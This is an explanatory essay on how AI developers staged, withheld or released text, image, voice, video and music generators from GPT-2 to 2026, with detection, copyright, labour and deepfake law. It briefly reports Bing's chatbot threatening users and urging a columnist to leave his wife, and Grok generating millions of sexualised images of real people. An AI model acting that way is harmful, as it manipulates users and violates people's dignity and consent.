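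OpenAI said in November that these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, since the step up from the version already public seemed small. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow, but each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. The full model scored significantly higher than the 355-million version, the largest one public until August. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, it can release a system of almost any strength by taking small enough steps.

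Machine-written text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy, about 9% of the flagged posts in this example would be human-written.

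Text from larger models was also harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues reported that a simple detector, based only on which words and word pairs appeared, was 88% accurate on the smallest model's text and 74% accurate on the largest's, where random guessing would score 50%. People could evade detection by retraining the model on other text or changing how it generated words.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They then had each version continue the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs mostly kept to the vocabulary and opinions of their sources, although the white supremacist output attacked Christianity for a few lines before attacking Islam again. The experiment showed that someone with the model could produce propaganda in a given style. It did not test whether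 the propaganda would persuade anyone, or whether extremists wanted it.

OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. People discussed misusing it after the February announcement, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of this discussion to the press coverage, so announcing the danger had attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. By November, the company had found no one writing code to use the model for spam or phishing. It acknowledged that it would probably not see what a skilled criminal group or a government was doing.

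### Others build it anyway

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them kept their versions private. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He explained in an *Addendum* that his model was imperfect but might save someone the cost of building a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message. But he later helped found EleutherAI, which published the open language model GPT-J.

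Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of OpenAI's GPT-2 in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues said they had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and gathered training text by following OpenAI's description. Google supplied about $50,000 worth of cloud computing for the training through a research programme. On most standard tests, their 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as OpenAI's.

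The students said they published the model because so many people could repeat their work that secrecy protected nobody, and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text that such models generated. The first reason was strong, though replication was harder than they made it sound. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complained of confusing documentation and of faults he could find only by trial and error.

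The second reason was weaker. OpenAI found that RoBERTa, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training such a detector requires samples of the generator's writing, and in May OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 samples per model without releasing the larger models. Researchers still needed the model itself to study the effects of retraining it.

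The withheld data could be replaced too. Brown University graduate students created a substitute, which people were downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to the university's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

A model much like the full GPT-2 was therefore public about six months after OpenAI announced the original. OpenAI waited almost three months more to release its own, though the delay no longer prevented anyone from obtaining the capability. In November, it acknowledged that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

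### Two verdicts on GPT-2

OpenAI concluded that the process had worked. It had found many good uses, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar, and little sign of planned misuse. Solaiman and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had to negotiate each sharing agreement separately, and that it mostly could not find out how far the replications had got because other laboratories kept unpublished work private. This was a serious gap, because whether it made sense to wait depended on what those laboratories were about to do.

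MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected outside opinions in August. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment that had made researchers debate when to publish. Cohen thought it had slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, said the delay had done little good because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later models. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, approved of a gradual release but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

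These opinions are more compatible than they sound. There is little evidence that the delay prevented harm, because hardly anyone misused the public versions and the full model was only slightly more convincing. But the delay was also a trial of norms, and other developers followed it. The makers of Grover withheld its largest versions at first, the French-American company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

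OpenAI alone chose the partners and set the terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. Researchers who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish something unflattering, and a board would reduce that worry.

Solaiman reviewed systems announced from 2018 to 2022 and found that open release was usual before GPT-2 and that closed or limited release became more common afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open, while large companies tended to close the more powerful ones. GPT-2 may have made secrecy more acceptable, but the larger models were also expensive to build and could earn money. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020. Outsiders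 can't easily tell whether a company keeps such a model on its own servers for safety, profit or both.

### Google keeps its generators private

Google held back longer than OpenAI had, and with less publicity. In January 2020, it described a chatbot called Meena but declined to offer a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. On 18 May 2021, it announced a more capable successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). It warned that models trained on human language can absorb bias, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said it would test LaMDA against its published AI principles.

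Google kept LaMDA internal for over a year. In August 2022, it began letting small groups of Americans try the system in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which restricted them to a few set activities, such as breaking a goal down into steps. Two of LaMDA's leading developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left in 2021 after failing to get it released, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. They founded Character.AI, which opened similar chatbots to the public in September 2022.

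Google made the same choice about Imagen, which produced realistic images from written descriptions. When it announced the system on 23 May 2022, it released neither the code nor a public demonstration. The Imagen paper gave two main reasons: people might misuse the system, and Google had trained it partly on LAION-400M, a huge collection of pictures from the web that was known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Early tests also suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

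A month later, on 22 June, Google announced a second image generator, Parti, with up to 20 billion parameters, and said it would not release the model, code or data without further safeguards.

OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2 mostly concerned malicious users, but Google also worried about how its systems would affect ordinary users who meant no harm. A developer can measure bias before release more easily than misuse, because it can run the prompts itself. But bias is never completely fixed, so it can justify waiting indefinitely unless the company says how much would be acceptable. Google had not publicly set such a threshold for either image generator.

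### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI limited access to DALL-E 2, the image generator it announced on 6 April 2022. It kept the model on its own servers and admitted people gradually from a waiting list. Before training, it had removed many violent and sexual pictures from the data. Its rules prohibited violent, adult and political images, and filters blocked prompts that broke those rules. OpenAI also took technical steps to prevent the model from producing realistic faces of real people.

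Access widened quickly. OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list on 20 July and abolished the list on 28 September. Solaiman noted that programs could call the model directly about seven months after the announcement. OpenAI said it had used the early months to improve its filters, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights, as it had with GPT-2.

By the time the waiting list ended, people could already use a image generator without joining it. Stability AI, a young company based in London, had published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, and the model ran on a good home graphics card. Users could delete its filter against sexual images, and Stability AI could hardly enforce the licence, which banned various harmful uses. People soon used open image models to make abusive pictures of real people.

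Stable Diffusion appeared less than five months after DALL-E 2 and three months after Imagen. It followed complicated descriptions less well than Imagen, but it was good enough for most of the uses that had worried Google and OpenAI. Its release is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Two large companies had judged that the public should not have unrestricted access to such a generator, but a much smaller company disagreed, and its decision alone was enough to provide that access.

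OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion was released. Competition may have affected when OpenAI did this more than whether it did, since it had been expanding access since the spring and gave better safeguards as its reason.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, published Galactica, a text generator trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. Meta presented it as a tool that could summarise research, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems. Users quickly found that it would write fluent nonsense in a scientific style, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November. The model's weights stayed public, so only people without the hardware or skill to run it lost access.

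OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had built it by further training one of its existing GPT-3.5 models to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, which had also been Galactica's main fault. A million people signed up within five days.

ChatGPT had better defences against misuse than Galactica, but both could produce false information, so that risk doesn't explain why Galactica disappeared and ChatGPT became famous. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, so its mistakes discredited it, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as something to experiment with, and people tolerated its errors because they found the new product remarkable. Meta's retreat suggests that criticism can make a company withdraw a system quickly when users don't yet depend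 on it. OpenAI would have lost far more by withdrawing ChatGPT after its first week.

### Google and Microsoft respond

Google's managers at first defended their caution. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI research Jeff Dean told employees that Google had more to lose than a small company if its chatbot gave wrong answers. The *New York Times* reported later that month that managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to work on AI products.

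On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for it contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to a waiting list of American and British users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who had tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it.

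Google had kept LaMDA from general use for 22 months because of bias, falsehood and harmful speech. These problems all remained in March 2023, although Google had worked on them and limited the length of Bard's conversations. The main change was commercial. While no rival had a popular chatbot, holding LaMDA back protected Google's reputation and did little harm to its business. Once ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business, Google seemed likely to lose customers if it kept waiting. Google's restraint was probably sincere, but it depended on market conditions that another company could change.

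Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, moved faster. On 7 February 2023, it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to selected users and started a waiting list for others. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger new model, which Microsoft confirmed only in March. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

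Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour exchange with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. It began relaxing the limits the following week.

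The episode supports both sides of the argument about learning from use. Microsoft discovered a serious fault that its own testing had missed or underrated, and because it hosted the model, it could reduce the problem in ten days without withdrawing the product. But the company had released an unfamiliar model to the public quickly, partly to embarrass a rival, and it was lucky that the fault was unpleasant rather than dangerous.

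The table compares when developers announced each withheld system with when the public could first use a similar one. The matches are rough, since no two systems had the same abilities.

| System withheld or restricted | Date announced or trained | Comparable public system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 18 months |
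| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 4½ months |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 3 months |
| Parti | 22 June 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 2 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 6 to 8 months |

### The delayed Claude

The last system in the table, the first version of Claude, was secret at the time. Anthropic disclosed in March 2023 that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it had begun offering Claude to customers now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. General commercial access began on 14 March 2023, about a year after training and three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

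In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used Anthropic's delay as an example of a costly signal, a statement or action that is more believable than mere talk because it would hurt the sender if it were insincere. They contrasted the delay with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which they thought had encouraged other companies to cut corners. They argued that Anthropic, by giving up early revenue, had made its professed concern for safety more credible and had avoided adding to the rush. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her about the paper.

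Observers could still learn something from the delay, even though no rival copied it. Suppose a delay costs any company 10 in lost sales and earns it a reputation for caution worth 6. A company that cares only about money will not wait. One that also values the extra time for safety research at 5 will, because the total benefit of 11 exceeds the lost sales. Observers who see a company wait can then infer that it cares about more than money, whatever its rivals do. If the delay costs only 3, perhaps because the product isn't ready to sell, both kinds of company will wait and observers will learn nothing.

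So the signal depends on outsiders knowing that the company could have released the system and gave up something substantial by not doing so. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was only a moderately strong signal. Claude evidently worked in 2022, but a new company with few staff and no customers might have needed months to prepare a product anyway, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay was voluntary.

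The signal also came too late to influence the most important decisions. A company that wants rivals to hold back too has to tell them it is doing so. Anthropic explained its delay publicly only after it was over, so the explanation could not have reassured OpenAI in November 2022 or Google that winter. Employees, customers and governments could still learn something from it about how Anthropic might behave next time. But Anthropic had shown only that it would avoid being the first to release such a model, since it released Claude once others had caught up.

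OpenAI had also held back a model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for more than six months before releasing it on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude. It also published a long account of GPT-4's risks. Imbrie and colleagues thought this should have counted as a signal of caution, but ChatGPT's launch had largely overshadowed it.

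## What followed the release of image, voice, music and video generators?

Developers of text generators worried mainly about misuse. Image, voice, music and video generators can also imitate a particular artist or performer without their consent. That person can complain, sue or strike, and the developer can often respond by changing the terms of release without withdrawing the system. The table compares four choices made between 2024 and 2026.

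| System and developer | What the developer did | Reason or selling point | What followed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Previewed it publicly on 29 March 2024 and let a few partners test it | Danger of impersonation | Other companies went on selling voice copying | Eligible customers only |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Opened an invitation-only video app on 30 September 2025 | Competing for viewers of short videos | Users copied famous characters and people, and OpenAI tightened the rules | App closed in April 2026 |
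| Grok's image editing (xAI) | Opened it to users of the social network X in December 2025 | Fewer restrictions than rivals | Millions of sexualised images in 11 days | Restricted since January 2026 |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | Launched it on 12 February 2026 | Cheaper production of films and advertisements | Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop | Available in some countries with extra blocks |

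### Voice Engine, held back

Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from 15 seconds of audio. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the sound matches how that speaker would probably read a given text. It needs no further training for each new speaker, so a short clip from the internet could be enough to copy a stranger's voice.

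OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and began showing a prototype to policymakers in the summer of 2023. The model supplied ChatGPT's voices from September 2023, and in November OpenAI added six voices for software developers. Professional actors had recorded all of these voices for the purpose. Customers could use them but could not give the model other voices to copy.

OpenAI then planned to sell the voice copying as well, offering it to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). It postponed the launch and published a preview three weeks later. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), it said that the risks were serious, particularly in an election year. Voters in New Hampshire had recently received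 automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice.

The partners who tested Voice Engine had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said any wide release should also include checks that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a way to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers, so the delay was meant partly to give other institutions time to adapt.

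OpenAI's delay in releasing Voice Engine widely also kept it from patients who would have benefited. Doctors in Rhode Island had used it, with a video from a school project, to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Several start-ups already sold voice copying, as Fortune (2024) noted, so OpenAI could not prevent impersonation by waiting. It could only avoid adding a cheap tool from the best-known company in the field, and how much fraud that prevented is unknown.

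OpenAI has since widened access slowly. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to its Custom Voices service, though still only for eligible customers. By October 2026, OpenAI let any API customer create an invented voice from a written description, but it still restricted copying voices from recordings. To have their voice copied, speakers must record a set sentence of consent, and the voice in the sample must match the voice in that recording. This is close to the check that OpenAI had called for in 2024. OpenAI's guide does not mention Voice Engine, so the service may run on a different model. Competitors are less strict about who may copy voices. xAI, for example, offers up to 30 copied voices free through its website, though it limits automated access to business customers.

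### Sora and its changing rules

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, in February 2024. OpenAI gave access to safety testers and some artists and film-makers. That November, a group of the artists put a working link to Sora online in protest, complaining that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI cut off access within about three hours. It released a version to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December.

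OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a stronger model that also produced speech and sound effects, along with an app for sharing the results. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising, that TikTok and YouTube get from short videos.

Sora 2 launched with different rules for people and for fictional characters. Living people had to opt in by recording a "cameo", a likeness they could then allow others to use, while owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out. An opt-out rule treats silence as permission, so owners have to find out about the system and object to it. Users were soon making videos of Pikachu, Mario and SpongeBob SquarePants, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.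 Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out.

OpenAI gave way within four days. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised character owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use of a character, and offered them a share of the revenue. He defended releasing first by saying that OpenAI had discussed all this beforehand but could only theorise until it had a product. OpenAI did learn some new things, such as that people made far more videos than expected, many of them for tiny audiences. But it could have predicted without a public release that studios would object to free use of their characters.

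The likeness rule also had a gap, because it protected living people but not historical figures, and users made videos of dead celebrities. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after his family complained about disrespectful videos. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora 2 could imitate him too, although he had never opted in, and OpenAI strengthened its blocks after he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. The *Sora 2 System Card*, which OpenAI published on launch day, had listed the use of people's likenesses without consent among the risks.

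The new limits made Sora less entertaining. The app had passed a million downloads in about ten days, faster than ChatGPT. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to figures in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes some of the loss of interest to the restrictions, but it is hard to say how much they contributed because novelty wears off anyway.

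In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license its characters for videos made by Sora users, some of which Disney would show on its own streaming service. The deal fell through because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that video used a lot of scarce computing power, which OpenAI wanted for products it could sell to businesses. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API.

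OpenAI changed Sora's rules after complaints, but it shut the app down because of the demand for computing power. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that a company will give up a popular system because of the harm it does. Closing the app did not help people whose likenesses were already circulating. According to the summary of Field (2026), *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, civil-society groups complained that these people had no redress.

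Sora may return through a start-up whose founders include the former Disney executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora's research. In October 2026, OpenAI was discussing giving the start-up access to the model. The start-up would sell tools to film-makers, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the company, according to Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) adds that the start-up would be able to customise the model extensively and might receive its weights. The parties had not concluded a deal.

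### Grok and sexualised images

The most serious harm in these four cases came from a simple editing tool. In late December 2025, X began letting people ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit pictures. Users asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Musk at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

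The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days and used an AI system to help classify them. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaling up gives

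12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Because the sample is so large, chance should shift this total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for images that appeared to show children, about 23,000, is less certain because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Given chance alone, the number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for any mistakes in judging ages.

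CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images is limited more by what it counted than by sampling error. It included images of people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The figure is therefore not a count of victims, and some of the images may have been harmless. The *New York Times* separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and groups, but both indicate that such images were being produced on an enormous scale.

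X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 and 9 January 2026. The British government objected that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Requiring payment reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but the company also earns money from those who remain. On 14 January X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, although Grok's separate app still made them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

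Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Some of the national bans ended after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The British media regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission did the same two weeks later. Blocking worked fastest because it immediately cut xAI off from a market, while an investigation has to establish what the company did and which law it broke.

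This harm was foreseeable. In August 2025, The Verge reported that xAI's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. That month, consumer and child-safety groups asked American authorities to investigate. One of them, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, reminded reporters the following January that it had warned of exactly this use. Unlike OpenAI with Voice Engine, xAI let anyone on X supply another person's likeness without giving that person a chance to agree or refuse.

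### Seedance and the studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting in a ruined city spread quickly. Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, posted, "It's likely over for us" (Fortune, 2026). Disney sent ByteDance a legal demand the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney accused ByteDance of training the model on Disney's works without payment and supplying the model with a "pirated library" of Disney characters.

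Paramount Skydance sent a similar letter, and SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and faces. ByteDance replied on 16 February that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the association, which represents the major studios, was not satisfied and sent the letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company.

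The studios objected both to the data ByteDance used to train Seedance and to the model's reproduction of existing characters. IP Helpdesk (2026), a European Union advice service, treats these as separate questions. ByteDance could deal with the second complaint in days by adding a filter on names and faces. The first would remain even if Seedance stopped reproducing the characters, because ByteDance could resolve it only by paying or by retraining the model without the disputed films.

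Disney's dispute with ByteDance was over who controlled Disney's characters and who got paid, not over AI video itself. Disney had agreed to license its characters for Sora only two months earlier, so it could still reach a deal with ByteDance. Screenwriters have less to gain from such a deal, because a studio can license a character to an AI company without needing more scripts.

ByteDance postponed a wider international launch of Seedance in March, according to The Information. Later that month it began adding Seedance to its editing app CapCut in several countries, mostly in Asia and Latin America, and blocked videos based on pictures of real faces. As with Sora, objections changed what the system would do and where people could use it, but did not prevent its release.

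### How copyright and contracts shape release

Music companies have gone further and obtained control over what users may do with the songs they generate. In June 2024, the three largest record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, which generate complete songs from written requests. Suno and Udio had released their services first and defended the training as lawful afterwards.

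Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to build a licensed service for 2026 in which people could make and alter songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio stopped downloads at once, which angered subscribers who had paid to make songs they could keep. It then gave them 48 hours to download their existing songs. Warner settled with Udio in November on similar terms.

Warner's agreement with Suno, also from November 2025, was looser. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and paying users would get a limited number of downloads each month. Under both of Warner's agreements, artists could choose whether to let the services use their names, voices and likenesses. Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno.

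These "walled gardens" keep the output, as well as the model, on the company's servers. A song that stays inside Udio can't compete with human recordings on Spotify or collect royalties there. This protects the record companies better than a filter would, because it works even when the song doesn't resemble any particular artist's work. But it also makes the song much less useful to an amateur who wants to put it in a film or sell it. Developers of open-weight generators can't enforce such terms.

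Licences are attractive partly because the law is unsettled. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was "fair use", an exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. He did not extend this ruling to the millions of pirated books Anthropic had stored. Anthropic agreed to settle that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

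Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but gave authors a better argument for future cases. He thought a model could harm the market for human work by flooding it with competing material, even if it copied no passage from anyone. The authors suing Meta lost because they presented too little evidence of this harm. If other courts accept his reasoning, a developer's liability could depend on how widely it releases a model, since a model that few people use can't flood a market.

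Two European rulings in November 2025 bear on the release of open weights. The High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, whose release of Stable Diffusion had let people run an image generator on home computers. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures used in its training. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The facts differed, but on the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who publishes the weights of a model that has memorised a work might be distributing a copy of it.

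An American appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision a year later. A studio that used AI to generate a whole film with no human contribution could not stop others from copying it in the United States. This gives commercial users a reason to keep people involved, although how much human work copyright requires is still disputed.

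Unions could not regulate the companies that make these systems, but they have negotiated limits on how entertainment companies use them. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won terms that bar studios from crediting AI as a writer, requiring writers to use it, or giving them AI-written material without disclosing that AI wrote it. SAG-AFTRA's film and television agreement of the same year requires consent and payment before a studio makes or uses a digital replica of an actor. Its 2024 agreement with record companies requires the same for replicas of singers' voices, and its 2025 video-game agreement lets performers suspend their consent during a strike.

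These contracts bind only the employers who sign them, and ByteDance had signed none of them when it released Seedance. They protect actors more against being copied than against being replaced, because the replacement might be an invented performer who resembles nobody. The 2023 agreement does not forbid studios from using such a performer, but it requires them to notify the union and bargain when they want to do so.

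### What happened to variety and work

Easier access to generators may make individual works better but more alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. A third had no AI help, a third could request one idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. About 600 readers judged the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness included being suitable for the audience and worth publishing.

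Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on the ten-word creativity test. But the stories by people who had AI ideas were more similar to one another, by 10.7% when writers could get one idea. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the system but readers get less variety.

Later research mostly agrees. In 2025, Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.27 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. In an experiment that Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same year, nine people who had used ChatGPT to invent a toy independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

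The experiments used short tasks, and most participants used the same model once. A novelist who spends a year rejecting a model's suggestions might produce quite different work. Several competing models, or one model that users can retrain, might also preserve more variety than a single popular chatbot. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when many people accept one system's first suggestions, though many people presumably do use it that way.

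The evidence on income is less direct. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) studied almost 1.4 million jobs advertised on a large freelancing website between July 2021 and July 2023. To control for general changes in demand, they compared work that AI could do with work that depended more on manual skills, before and after the new systems appeared. After the main image generators came out in 2022, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to those for the more manual work. Advertisements for writing jobs fell by about 30% after ChatGPT came out.

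The comparison makes it likely that the generators caused much of the decline, since a general slump should have affected both groups. But it covers only one website and ends before good AI video existed. It also counts advertised jobs, not earnings, and an illustrator may find other clients or use AI to finish more work. In the study, the remaining jobs were somewhat more complex and better paid, which helps experienced freelancers more than beginners.

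The supply of AI-generated music grew quickly, but its audience remained small. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer thought that up to 70% of that was fraud, in which people use automated players to collect royalties. Human musicians had therefore lost few real listeners on Deezer to fully generated songs by then, though fraudulent plays take money from a shared royalty fund.

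The main argument for release is that the generators let people make things they could not make before. Suno said in 2025 that nearly 100 million people had used it to make music, and few of them could have hired a band. A small film-maker can test a scene without paying for a set. With AI help, the weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment wrote stories that readers enjoyed more. Altman called Sora's videos "interactive fan fiction" and said some owners of characters were excited about it. Waiting for every artist to agree would also prevent any release.

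Supporters can also point to YouTube. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes how the site was full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to check uploads against a database of protected works, and how it later became a source of income for many creators. The comparison works fairly well for copyright, where later payment can make up for earlier use, but badly for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her. It also offers little to an illustrator who has lost clients, unless some of the new revenue goes to people whose work the generator learned from but does not visibly copy.

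### Laws on abusive images

Lawmakers have moved faster on sexual images made without consent than on artists' income, probably because hardly anyone defends making such images. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, creating such images without consent became an offence in February 2026. Both laws mostly target the person who makes or shares the image, or the platform that hosts it.

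Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, even when no real child appears in it. The outcry over Grok prompted the ban, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the European Parliament members behind the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

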